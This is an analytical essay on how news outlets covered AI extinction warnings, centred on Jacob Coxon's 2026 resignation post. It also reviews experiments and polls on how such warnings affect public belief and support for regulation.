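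The sites' AI coverage grew from an average of 132 articles a month to 842, so the number that mentioned human-level AI rose from 15 to 100 in six months, even though the share stayed the same. People who read the news in general would have come across the subject nearly seven times as often, though anyone who read only about AI would have noticed no change. The study ended on 31 May 2023, the day after the 22-word statement came out, so it missed most of what journalists wrote about the statement.

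Piper and Pearman had two AI models state the moral of each article and reduce it to a few keywords. They counted an article as cautionary if any keyword was on a list that includes risk and safety but also privacy, fairness and trust. North American articles about AI were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than articles from China, India and the Middle East. After they accounted for how negative the articles were, the gap fell to 5.0 points. They conclude that the difference comes largely from a more negative press, rather than from a special concern about AI. They estimate that about 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with about 41% of those on other subjects.

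This explanation is plausible, but the adjustment may remove too much. The models rated how favourably each article presented AI, and an article that presents AI unfavourably will usually have a cautionary moral. Adjusting for that rating would shrink the gap even if North American journalists were especially worried about AI. The rating also makes little sense for articles on other subjects. The choice of newspapers matters too, since one of the two Chinese papers, *China Daily*, is state-run.

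Piper and Pearman did not measure talk of extinction. An article about a biased hiring program, for example, could have fairness as its moral and would count as cautionary. The North American articles were most negative when they covered politics, and were also negative on law, media and entertainment, which doesn't suggest that extinction was the main worry.

Most of the earlier studies that Ryazanov and colleagues review found that news coverage of AI before ChatGPT was positive overall, which counts against the idea that the press has always frightened people about AI. Some of the studies found the coverage becoming slightly more negative. One team found no negative bias in *The New York Times* between 1956 and 2018.

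To test the critics' charge properly, researchers would have to separate extinction from other dangers. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), Gilardi and colleagues have proposed four suitable categories for narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of the two, and effective accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible. Researchers could then record whether an article about extinction explains how it would happen, states how likely it is and quotes somebody who disagrees.

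### A mild letter and its headlines

About 70 researchers met for three days in Puerto Rico to discuss AI safety, and the Future of Life Institute then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The letter, which Hawking and Musk signed in January 2015, was mostly optimistic, with a brief mention of "potential pitfalls".

The journalist Erik Sofge, in Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), attacked CNET and BBC News for presenting an open letter on AI as a call to protect humanity from machines and rein in research. Neither outlet's story quoted anyone who had helped write the letter. Reporters instead kept reusing old remarks by Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers. Sofge thought they did this partly to save time and partly because asking more questions would have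 weakened the frightening story.

Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to the letter, said it was meant to calm the hysteria and draw attention to nearer problems, such as mortgage software that might break the law by digging too deeply into an applicant's data. He said one could worry about AI taking over, but "it's not that big of a worry for us". Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, was alarmed that the coverage had been almost entirely about superintelligence.

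Sofge was right about the letter, and it was reasonable to expect reporters to make two phone calls. But the organisers had made reporters' work harder by holding the meeting in secret and refusing to release a full list of attendees. Sofge also went too far when he told readers that journalists "are lying to you". After the article came out, Musk announced that he was giving $10 million for research to keep AI beneficial, which the institute would distribute as grants. He spoke of disasters from which civilisation might not recover. Sofge added a note saying he had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. So the headlines misdescribed the letter but were close to what some of its supporters believed.

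The institute published a mild document that many researchers could agree on, but reporters wrote about its most frightening supporters. Advocates who publish a cautious text have little control over the headlines if its supporters have said more alarming things elsewhere.

Selman's reassurance also shows how quickly an expert's view can become outdated. In 2015 he saw real, perhaps fundamental, barriers to computers becoming great mathematicians. Eleven years later an OpenAI model solved Erdős's geometry problem. A reporter who quoted him in 2015 would still have done the job well, because he was a relevant expert giving his reasons.

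### Coxon in the news

In September 2026 journalists no longer had to exaggerate, because Jacob Coxon's resignation post said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. An accurate headline could be more frightening than anything the BBC had printed in 2015. PBS News Hour opened with the story the day after the post appeared, when it had more than 70 million views. Within a few weeks, an insurance news site had covered the subject.

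The headlines used variations on the word "doom". Gizmodo called Coxon an "AI doomlord", and Lichtenberg wrote of an "AI doomer moment". Coxon himself finds the word over the top, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. But journalists are not solely responsible for the comparisons with films, since Coxon told CBS News in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) that the development of AI "doesn't look that different from say, 'Terminator'".

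Short summaries of the same interview could leave opposite impressions. TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) summed up Coxon's CNN interview with Anderson Cooper as saying that people don't have to worry about AI wiping out the world "... yet". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, described Cooper looking worried as Coxon told viewers that the human species might not be here in five years. Both could be fair, since Coxon fears future systems. But someone who saw only TMZ's version would have been much like Alexander's reader, who learned that carbon dioxide levels were not that high yet.

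#### How would it happen?

Many outlets offered to explain how AI could cause human extinction. Brown (2026) did so for Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website, promised the route to extinction in its headline. Tom's Guide, which mostly reviews phones and laptops, offered a "breakdown" of Coxon's "doomsday warning" in *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. The article began by saying that the week had left millions of people worried about the future of human existence.

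Coxon's warning was hard to break down in this way because it was mainly about how the companies behave. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* was careful to point out that Coxon had called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, not fake. A reporter could investigate that specific claim, but it doesn't explain how a machine would kill anyone. When CNN asked him how that could happen, he mentioned the Hugging Face break-in, and Ball has already complained that nobody pressed Coxon further.

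The Associated Press tried to explain the risk in an article that many outlets carried. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) introduced it with three possibilities: AI might design an unstoppable disease, start a nuclear war or turn the whole Earth into paper clip factories. The last comes from a thought experiment about a machine that pursues a harmless goal without limit. It illustrates *why* a machine might destroy people, while the disease and the war are ways it might do so. Listed together, they look like three rival predictions, and the paper clips look by far the silliest. The explanation would be clearer if it gave the reason first and then the methods as examples.

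#### How likely, and who says so?

The most widely circulated number was Hubinger's estimate of more than 10%. It came from a post on X that had 37 million views when Marcus copied it the next day. The post made clear whose estimate it was and what period it covered, though Hubinger gave no calculation. NDTV printed the figure with his caveat about present models, which took only a couple of extra sentences.

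The summary of Brown's article said that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade", according to people in the industry. It includes a source and a time limit, but no probability. The time limit is also ambiguous. Coxon wrote about the end of *the* decade, about four years away, and Hubinger wrote about the *next* decade, which runs to 2036.

The difference affects the numbers. If somebody spreads a 10% chance of catastrophe evenly over ten years, the chance of one by the end of 2030 is about 4%. (The even spread is only for illustration, since Hubinger expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet.) A person with this view would be badly frightened but would still expect humanity to survive through 2030.

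#### Who disagrees?

NPR's Scott Detrow interviewed Coxon as the only guest in *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026). This format includes no dissenting expert, so the presenter has to ask the sceptical questions. *PBS News Hour* discussed the story with Amrith Ramkumar, a reporter for *The Wall Street Journal*. A reporter can describe both sides of a dispute but is less well placed than a researcher to say where the argument fails.

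Many outlets sought and found confirmation of Coxon's factual claim about what people in the industry believe. Besides Hubinger, Fortune (2026) quoted Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. This was good reporting on the claim, but it does not show that those beliefs are right. Hubinger and Marks also work at the same company and may share assumptions that an outsider would question.

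News coverage sometimes included the sceptics but made them easy to miss. WGAU, a Georgia radio station, republished the Associated Press explainer as *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). The web page's title included "and their skeptics", but the article's headline did not. The headlines at ABC News and on the insurance site Claims Journal, which ran *AI Doomsday Scenarios Researchers Say Could Put Humanity at Risk* (2026), also left them out. By the end of the month, CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026) focused on the disagreement, with experts discussing whether anyone should take the declarations seriously.

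### Marcus's answer to Cooper

Marcus explained his disagreement at length in an essay he wrote the day after the CNN interview. He defended Coxon against people who had called him an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. He valued the post as testimony about what researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic think, and found it terrifying that they had talked themselves into continuing work they considered so dangerous. But he saw less reason to trust them on how the world works outside their speciality.

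His main objection is that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted to take over, somebody would still have to explain how they would kill every person. He has never seen anyone do this in a sophisticated way. The best attempt he knows is in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, but he finds that part weak and unconvincing. He also thinks people who imagine a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

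Television interviewers should have asked this question. The word "all" is especially hard to defend, because killing everyone, including people on remote islands and in submarines, is much harder than killing most people. But the weakness of one scenario doesn't settle the matter, and Marcus would be making the mistake about the 5th Battalion if he argued that it did. He partly avoids this by saying that no advocate has offered a good route to extinction. Advocates would reply that a weaker player can't predict a stronger one's moves, and that permanently losing control would be a catastrophe even if some people survived.

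Marcus's headline is less careful than his essay. "No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030" is a flat denial, while Coxon had said that people in the industry believe it *could* happen. Even if Marcus is right about 2030, more than half of Hubinger's decade remains. In the essay, Marcus accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent eventually, and doubts only that they are trying to take over now or will try in the near future.

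Marcus also argues that a decade of such warnings has made the leading AI companies richer, because investors put in billions more each time they hear one. This is a stronger form of Serazio's argument, and it needs the same evidence about investors. Marcus passes two of the three tests, since he quotes the probability in its author's own words and explains what he finds wrong with the mechanism. He fails the third because he doesn't present the other side.

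Gizmodo instead called Coxon's warning "not-at-all breaking news", because industry leaders had said such things before and Coxon did not claim to be revealing a secret. That is a fair point about the warning's news value, but a strange reason to be relaxed about it, since repeated warnings do not make a danger smaller.

### How one editor decides

John Mecklin edits the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945 and which now also covers climate change, biological threats and AI. A week after the 22-word statement, the *Columbia Journalism Review* published a *Q&A* (2023) in which Mike Laws asked him by email how AI fitted in. The introduction quotes Mecklin's general rule, from an earlier interview, that the *Bulletin* covers "the most important things first and most strongly", because if people ignore the existential issues, there will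 be no civilisation left in which other issues could matter.

The rule works well for nuclear weapons, since nobody doubts that they exist or what they do, but it is harder to apply to AI because an editor first has to decide whether AI is an existential issue. Mecklin said that scientists and policy experts disagree significantly about whether machine superintelligence will ever exist and how long it might take. In 2020 he had treated new technologies mainly as a factor that could make nuclear war and climate change more dangerous. An editor who takes that view can cover AI seriously without settling the dispute, for example by reporting on automation in nuclear command.

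CJR's introduction suggests that although experts may not agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, the fact that they are debating it seems to make it an existential question. This is a reasonable argument for covering the debate but a poor guide to how much coverage to give it, because experts can debate remote possibilities as well as likely ones, and front pages have limited room.

Laws had read the *Bulletin*'s article on the statement as sceptical. He asked whether it was odd to criticise AI developers for sounding the alarm about their own work, when the *Bulletin*'s founders had done the same. Mecklin replied that the article only noted that AI already does harm and that some observers wonder whether the warnings distract from it. He said the *Bulletin* had always published conflicting views, and pointed to a *Newsweek* article, co-written by the *Bulletin*'s chief executive,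 that called AI the nuclear bomb of the 21st century. Even in this careful exchange, Laws brought up Skynet and asked to be forgiven for it, and Mecklin used the comparison in his answer.

Publishing conflicting views in separate articles works for a magazine whose regular readers will see several of them. Most people who heard about Coxon saw only one clip or headline, often on a phone, so an opposing article elsewhere on the same site did not reach them. An editor with that audience has to include the disagreement in the article itself, which in a short report may mean cutting a paragraph about Coxon to make room for somebody like Marcus.

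## What experiments show about extinction warnings

Editors who include a sceptic, campaigners who prefer to talk about jobs and critics who call extinction warnings a distraction are all guessing how readers will respond. Since late 2022, researchers have tested some of those guesses by showing people warnings about AI and measuring the effects. The largest experiments test whether the warnings are a distraction. Most of the others are small, and several have no comparison group.

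### Do the warnings distract from present harms?

*Nature*'s editors and others claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this *distraction hypothesis* on 10,800 people. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran the experiments in 2024: one in February with 3,000 Americans, one in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and one in June with 4,800 Americans. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

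One group of participants read five headlines, with opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Another group read five about present harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants in February then rated how likely AI was to cause each harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi thought this question mixed up several things, so they later also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table gives the average effect of reading the catastrophe headlines. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after a correction explained below.

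| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms, if they happen | 1 to 10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rose by a quarter of a point, as it would if one reader in four moved up one point and the rest did not change their answers. Belief that AI can cause present harms did not fall, as we would expect if the headlines distracted people from those harms, and in February it rose a little.

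The fall of 0.42 in May is the only result here that supports the critics. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. They therefore corrected for the number of tests, and the fall then narrowly missed the threshold (an adjusted P value of 0.051). In June the same rating rose slightly. The published P value implies that the June result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which makes a fall as large as the one in May unlikely.

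Another possible explanation for the May result is that people who have just read about human extinction might call the impact of biased software less significant by comparison, but still care about it just as much.

In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. In survey data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking, the organisation whose podcast interviewed Soares, found that people who worried more about one of 16 concerns tended to worry more about the others. Hoes and Gilardi's analysis treats existential and present risks as distinct, but both findings can be right, because distinct concerns can still be correlated, as height and weight are. The survey can't show that frightening someone about extinction makes them worry more about jobs, since some people may just worry about everything. But it gives little sign of two camps that each ignore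 the other's danger.

These results are strong evidence against one version of the distraction argument, in which readers have a fixed amount of concern and extinction warnings use it up. But *Nature*'s complaint was also about reporters, funders and legislators, and a paid survey in which participants look at five headlines once can't test that. A participant can give both kinds of harm a high rating, but an editor has to choose which stories to run. If the editor drops an investigation into a biased hiring program to make room for Coxon, readers may stay just as worried about bias but never learn about that program.

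Researchers could look for this kind of displacement by counting what newspapers print, what foundations fund and what committees discuss in the months after a prominent warning. They would have to count totals as well as shares, because overall coverage of AI has grown so much.

### Do the warnings move people to act?

Belief in a risk is of limited use to campaigners unless people act on it. Trippenbach and colleagues, who advise campaigners to start with familiar harms, tried to find out which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk.

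The researchers used a method called *maximum difference scaling*. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the participant picked the most and least compelling. On average, each participant saw each message a little more than three times. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. The method prevents people from giving every message a high mark, a common problem when they rate messages one at a time.

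Of the themes tested, jobs scored highest and children also did very well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Each score is the percentage of people who pick a message as the most compelling minus the percentage who pick it as the least compelling. The scores rank the messages against each other, but they do not show that any message fails. In the invented example below, everybody agrees on which message is the most compelling and which is the least, and 5% of people would sign a petition if they read nothing.

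| Message | Would sign after reading it, case A | Would sign after reading it, case B | Score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40% | 8% | +100 |
| Children | 38% | 7% | 0 |
| Weapons | 36% | 6% | 0 |
| Extinction | 34% | 5% | −100 |

The extinction message makes people almost seven times as likely to sign in case A and has no effect in case B, but the scores are identical in both cases. Every question also produces one "least compelling" choice for each "most compelling" choice, so some messages have to score below average even if all 18 are excellent. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by showing each message to a separate group, showing another group nothing, and counting the signatures from each group.

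A low score can also come from one badly written message. One message in the mental health theme described an AI that "was a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have risen to about zero. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the subject of a message mattered more than the tactic it used, but they tested only three messages on extinction, a tiny sample of the ways to talk about it.

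The middling score for weapons does not fit easily with Trippenbach and colleagues' theory that people shut out reminders of death. Weapons of mass destruction are at least as deadly a subject as mental health or inequality, yet they scored better than both. The researchers attribute this to worries about global security at the time, which suggests that a deadly danger can hold people's attention when it is already in the news. The ranking may have changed since October 2025, because the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation came many months later.

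The researchers' organisations work on public campaigns, so a clear ranking of messages is useful to them. But the researchers also fear extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction message to rank last.

A separate experiment supports one of their recommendations, to tell vivid stories about individual people. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable victim raised it more than stories told through statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. An advocate who fears extinction has no such victim to write about, and the nearest substitute may be a particular incident or a particular frightened insider.

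#### Fear with something to do

Psychologists have studied frightening messages, known as fear appeals, for decades, mostly about dangers such as smoking. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. On average, a fear appeal shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 61st percentile. Fear appeals worked better when they also described something people could do about the danger, but they still had some effect when they didn't. The analysis found no circumstances in which they backfired.

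This is much more encouraging for advocates who speak bluntly than the research on reminders of death. But it may not apply as well to superintelligence as to smoking, which a smoker can give up. Someone frightened of superintelligence can write to a senator, but may reasonably doubt that one letter will stop it.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, a 2023 Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna, tested this combination on AI. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different article, and the fourth was a control. All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One focused only on the danger, another stressed promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

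The fearful article raised people's estimate of the risk the most. Nine percent of its readers rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, even though readers found it less credible.

Support for a federal regulator followed a different pattern. All three articles raised it above the control group's level, and the hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the three could be due to chance. Support was more likely among people who believed that regulation would work and among those who felt afraid. This fits wider research showing that fear and a believable remedy both help persuade people. The results also give advocates a reason to match an article's tone to their request, since a frightening article may suit a call for a pause better than a call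 for a regulator.

Johanna warns that the work tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could also explain the results. It measured what people said they would support or do. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their main article is about beliefs. The evidence on whether extinction warnings lead to action is therefore mostly about stated intentions.

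### Does a fuller explanation persuade better than alarm?

The earliest studies showed people news items. In December 2022 Alexia Georgiadis surveyed 500 Americans and Dutch people for the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that wants the public to know more about existential risks. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023) reports that participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3% after they read an article or watched a video. Videos raised it more than articles did.

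The Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise in April 2023 with 350 Americans and seven new items. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* produced the largest rise in the average estimate, 11 percentage points. Another *TIME* article, co-written by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, produced one of the smallest, about four points. Longer articles seemed to lead more people to name AI among the most likely causes of extinction, which gives some support to the case for full explanations.

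But the evidence that length matters is weak. The few articles tested also differed in outlet, writer and argument, and the *Washington Post*'s did much worse than a *Salon* article of similar length. Only 50 people saw each item, so two items had to differ by nearly 20 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. After reading *The Economist*'s article, 52% of people ranked AI higher as a cause of extinction, compared with about 30% for the *Fox News* items, a difference that barely passes that threshold. People also trusted *The Economist* more, so its reputation could explain part of the difference.

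These results are also early, from a time when the idea that AI could cause extinction was new to most people. Before reading anything, about 7% of participants in December 2022 and about 12% in April 2023 named AI among three possible causes of extinction. A reader in late 2026 has probably seen the warning already and may be less surprised by it.

#### An argument about music

Neither study had a control group. People who have just read about AI killing everyone and are then asked for their estimate again can guess what the researcher hopes to see. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot study with a similar weakness. After reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, 52% of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned, but asking people whether an article has changed their minds encourages them to say yes.

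*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, shows how misleading such measurements can be. The group surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one short argument, rated it and estimated the probability again. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which had the same introduction as the others about AI threatening humanity but then argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music.

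Participants rated the argument about music as the third most compelling, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates, so the real arguments did have some effect. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and the rest didn't change it, for an average rise of about 1.3 percentage points. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

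In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments underneath, and 21 of the 40 participants lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. That sample is too small to conclude much from. But a full and fair explanation, of the kind Piper wrote, has to include objections, so if the result holds up, honest writers will sometimes frighten readers less than one-sided writers do. How much that matters depends on whether the advocate wants to inform people or alarm them. One reader suggested adding a reply to each counterargument, which is closer to what a long article does.

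The argument from expert opinion did worst. This surprised AI Impacts, because advocates use it often and the 22-word statement relied almost entirely on it. A commenter offered the good explanation that many participants found the experts' figure reassuring. The argument cited experts' estimate of around a 5% chance of extinction, but participants' own estimates already averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

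#### Replacing the chief executives with an incident

The research firm Engagious also had trouble persuading people by citing authorities. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. In a *dial test*, people turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part. In the first round, in late July, the script cited warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

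By the second round, in August, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in had come out, so the researchers rewrote the script around it. Most participants had not heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Dangers the first groups had dismissed as fear-mongering now seemed plausible. The researchers had expected that starting with present problems would win enough trust to introduce the catastrophic ones, but found they also needed an example of actual harm.

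The new script also admitted that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film. Participants responded by naming *2001*, *The Terminator*, *I, Robot* and particular episodes of *Star Trek*, but Engagious says they were persuaded anyway. This suggests that a warning can resemble a film and still persuade, which supports Yglesias's advice to accept the comparison and move on.

The report doesn't give the number of participants or say who paid for the research. The second script also differed from the first in several ways, so the break-in may not fully explain why it worked better. The researchers tested it against an optimistic script, but participants didn't believe many of that script's claims, such as miraculous gains in health and food production. A more believable optimistic script might have weakened the warning's effect more.

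#### An hour with Nate Soares

The longest explanation tested so far was a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on 89 people who answered the same questions before and after it. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that nobody did much to restrain AI companies.

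The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range, because people chose from seven ranges. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Out of 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate the objections. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, as we'd expect whether they had learned something or simply spent an hour with a persuasive speaker.

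The audience had chosen to attend a talk based on Soares's book, and 93% of them already agreed with the 22-word statement beforehand. There was no control group, and Soares was testing his own talk. Still, the result is better evidence than the dinners and endorsements he had relied on before, because anyone can see what share of the audience changed their minds.

An hour in a lecture hall therefore moved the average estimate about as much as a news item had in 2022. But the audiences started from very different estimates, and someone who already says 50% has less room to raise their estimate, so the similar shifts don't show that length makes no difference. None of these studies compared a bare warning with the same warning plus its reasons.

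#### What researchers wanted to read

Advocates also want to persuade the people who build AI. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) gave introductory texts and talks to 28 researchers who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical material by people in their own field. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, and the least popular was a philosophical report by Joe Carlsmith that many advocates admire. They complained about speculation, philosophy and an emphasis on fear, and asked for empirical evidence.

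This doesn't quite show that technical explanation persuades. Readers of the study noticed that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have liked them because they contained little to dispute. One reader thought that a researcher who enjoyed the posts would probably keep working exactly as before. Another suspected that the names mattered, since the same words would seem deep from a respected colleague but speculative from a stranger. Gates, whose own talk ranked near the top, agreed that status seemed important. Nobody has yet repeated the study with the names swapped.

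Gates had separately interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks, discussing arguments such as instrumental convergence with them. Five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, according to *Quantitative analysis of interviews*. The effect was self-reported and need not mean more worry. But most of the other studies measured opinions within minutes, and advocates of explanation can take encouragement that a conversation can still influence people months later, even when they had good reason to think they already understood the subject.

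### Worry and salience in 2026

Unlike experiments, which measure how a message affects the people who see it, polls measure public opinion, whatever its cause. Poll results in 2026 depended heavily on the question asked.

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June. In the survey, 27% thought human extinction because of AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as a top issue. They made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely.

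Some of the people who told pollsters "likely" may not have meant it, since the answer commits them to nothing. A commenter on the AI Impacts study remarked that the world would look quite different if ordinary people really expected what they say they do. Others may have meant it but see nothing they can do, and research on fear appeals would predict little action from them. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, thinks the danger remains theoretical to people until they see it in their own lives.

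Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in September, three weeks after Coxon resigned, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The gap between this figure and The Argument's 27% does not show that fear nearly tripled, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can be concerned about it and still call it unlikely. One poll also sampled all adults, while the other sampled registered voters.

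Headlines added to the confusion. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, wrote about a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk, a milder view than "terrified" suggests.

Poll questions repeated word for word are a better guide to change, and they mostly show less of it. In June 2025, 50% of Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A year later 52% did, a difference that could be due to chance. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March, even though the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's post had come in between. People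 may judge the chatbot on their phone separately from superintelligence, as Hubinger does.

One repeated question did show a large change, but only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. The share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The issue may be becoming politically divisive, as climate change did. The figures don't show why the gap opened. Liberals could be responding to the message, to its messengers or to the technology companies' friendliness with a Republican administration. Engagious found conservatives willing to support particular measures, though suspicious of "more regulation" in general.

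Support for action on AI is already wide. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Given four options on the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI down without stopping it. In October, 64% said it was developing too fast, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026). People can hold these views without expecting AI to cause extinction. The participants in Engagious's first round backed six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

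People may also have a different catastrophe in mind from the one advocates describe. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Campaigners can cite the 73% who fear for human survival, but many of those people may be thinking of terrorists and governments. A rule that keeps AI away from terrorists would do little about a machine with the wrong goal.

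Fear for jobs has been growing too. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their job obsolete rose seven points in a year, to 27%. Trippenbach and colleagues would expect concern about job loss to reach people more directly than extinction. Only a minority of workers have this worry, though, and Gallup published the figure a week after Coxon's post had drawn wide news coverage to a much larger fear.

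None of this had made AI a leading issue by the midterm elections. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that in late October, seven weeks after the post, voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war. Gallup and The Argument asked about priorities in different ways, so the two polls can't show whether AI moved up the list over the summer. Jain compares the situation to abortion. Polls had long shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but they didn't reveal how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. If AI follows that pattern, how much voters care about it will depend more on what AI systems do next than on how advocates word the warning.
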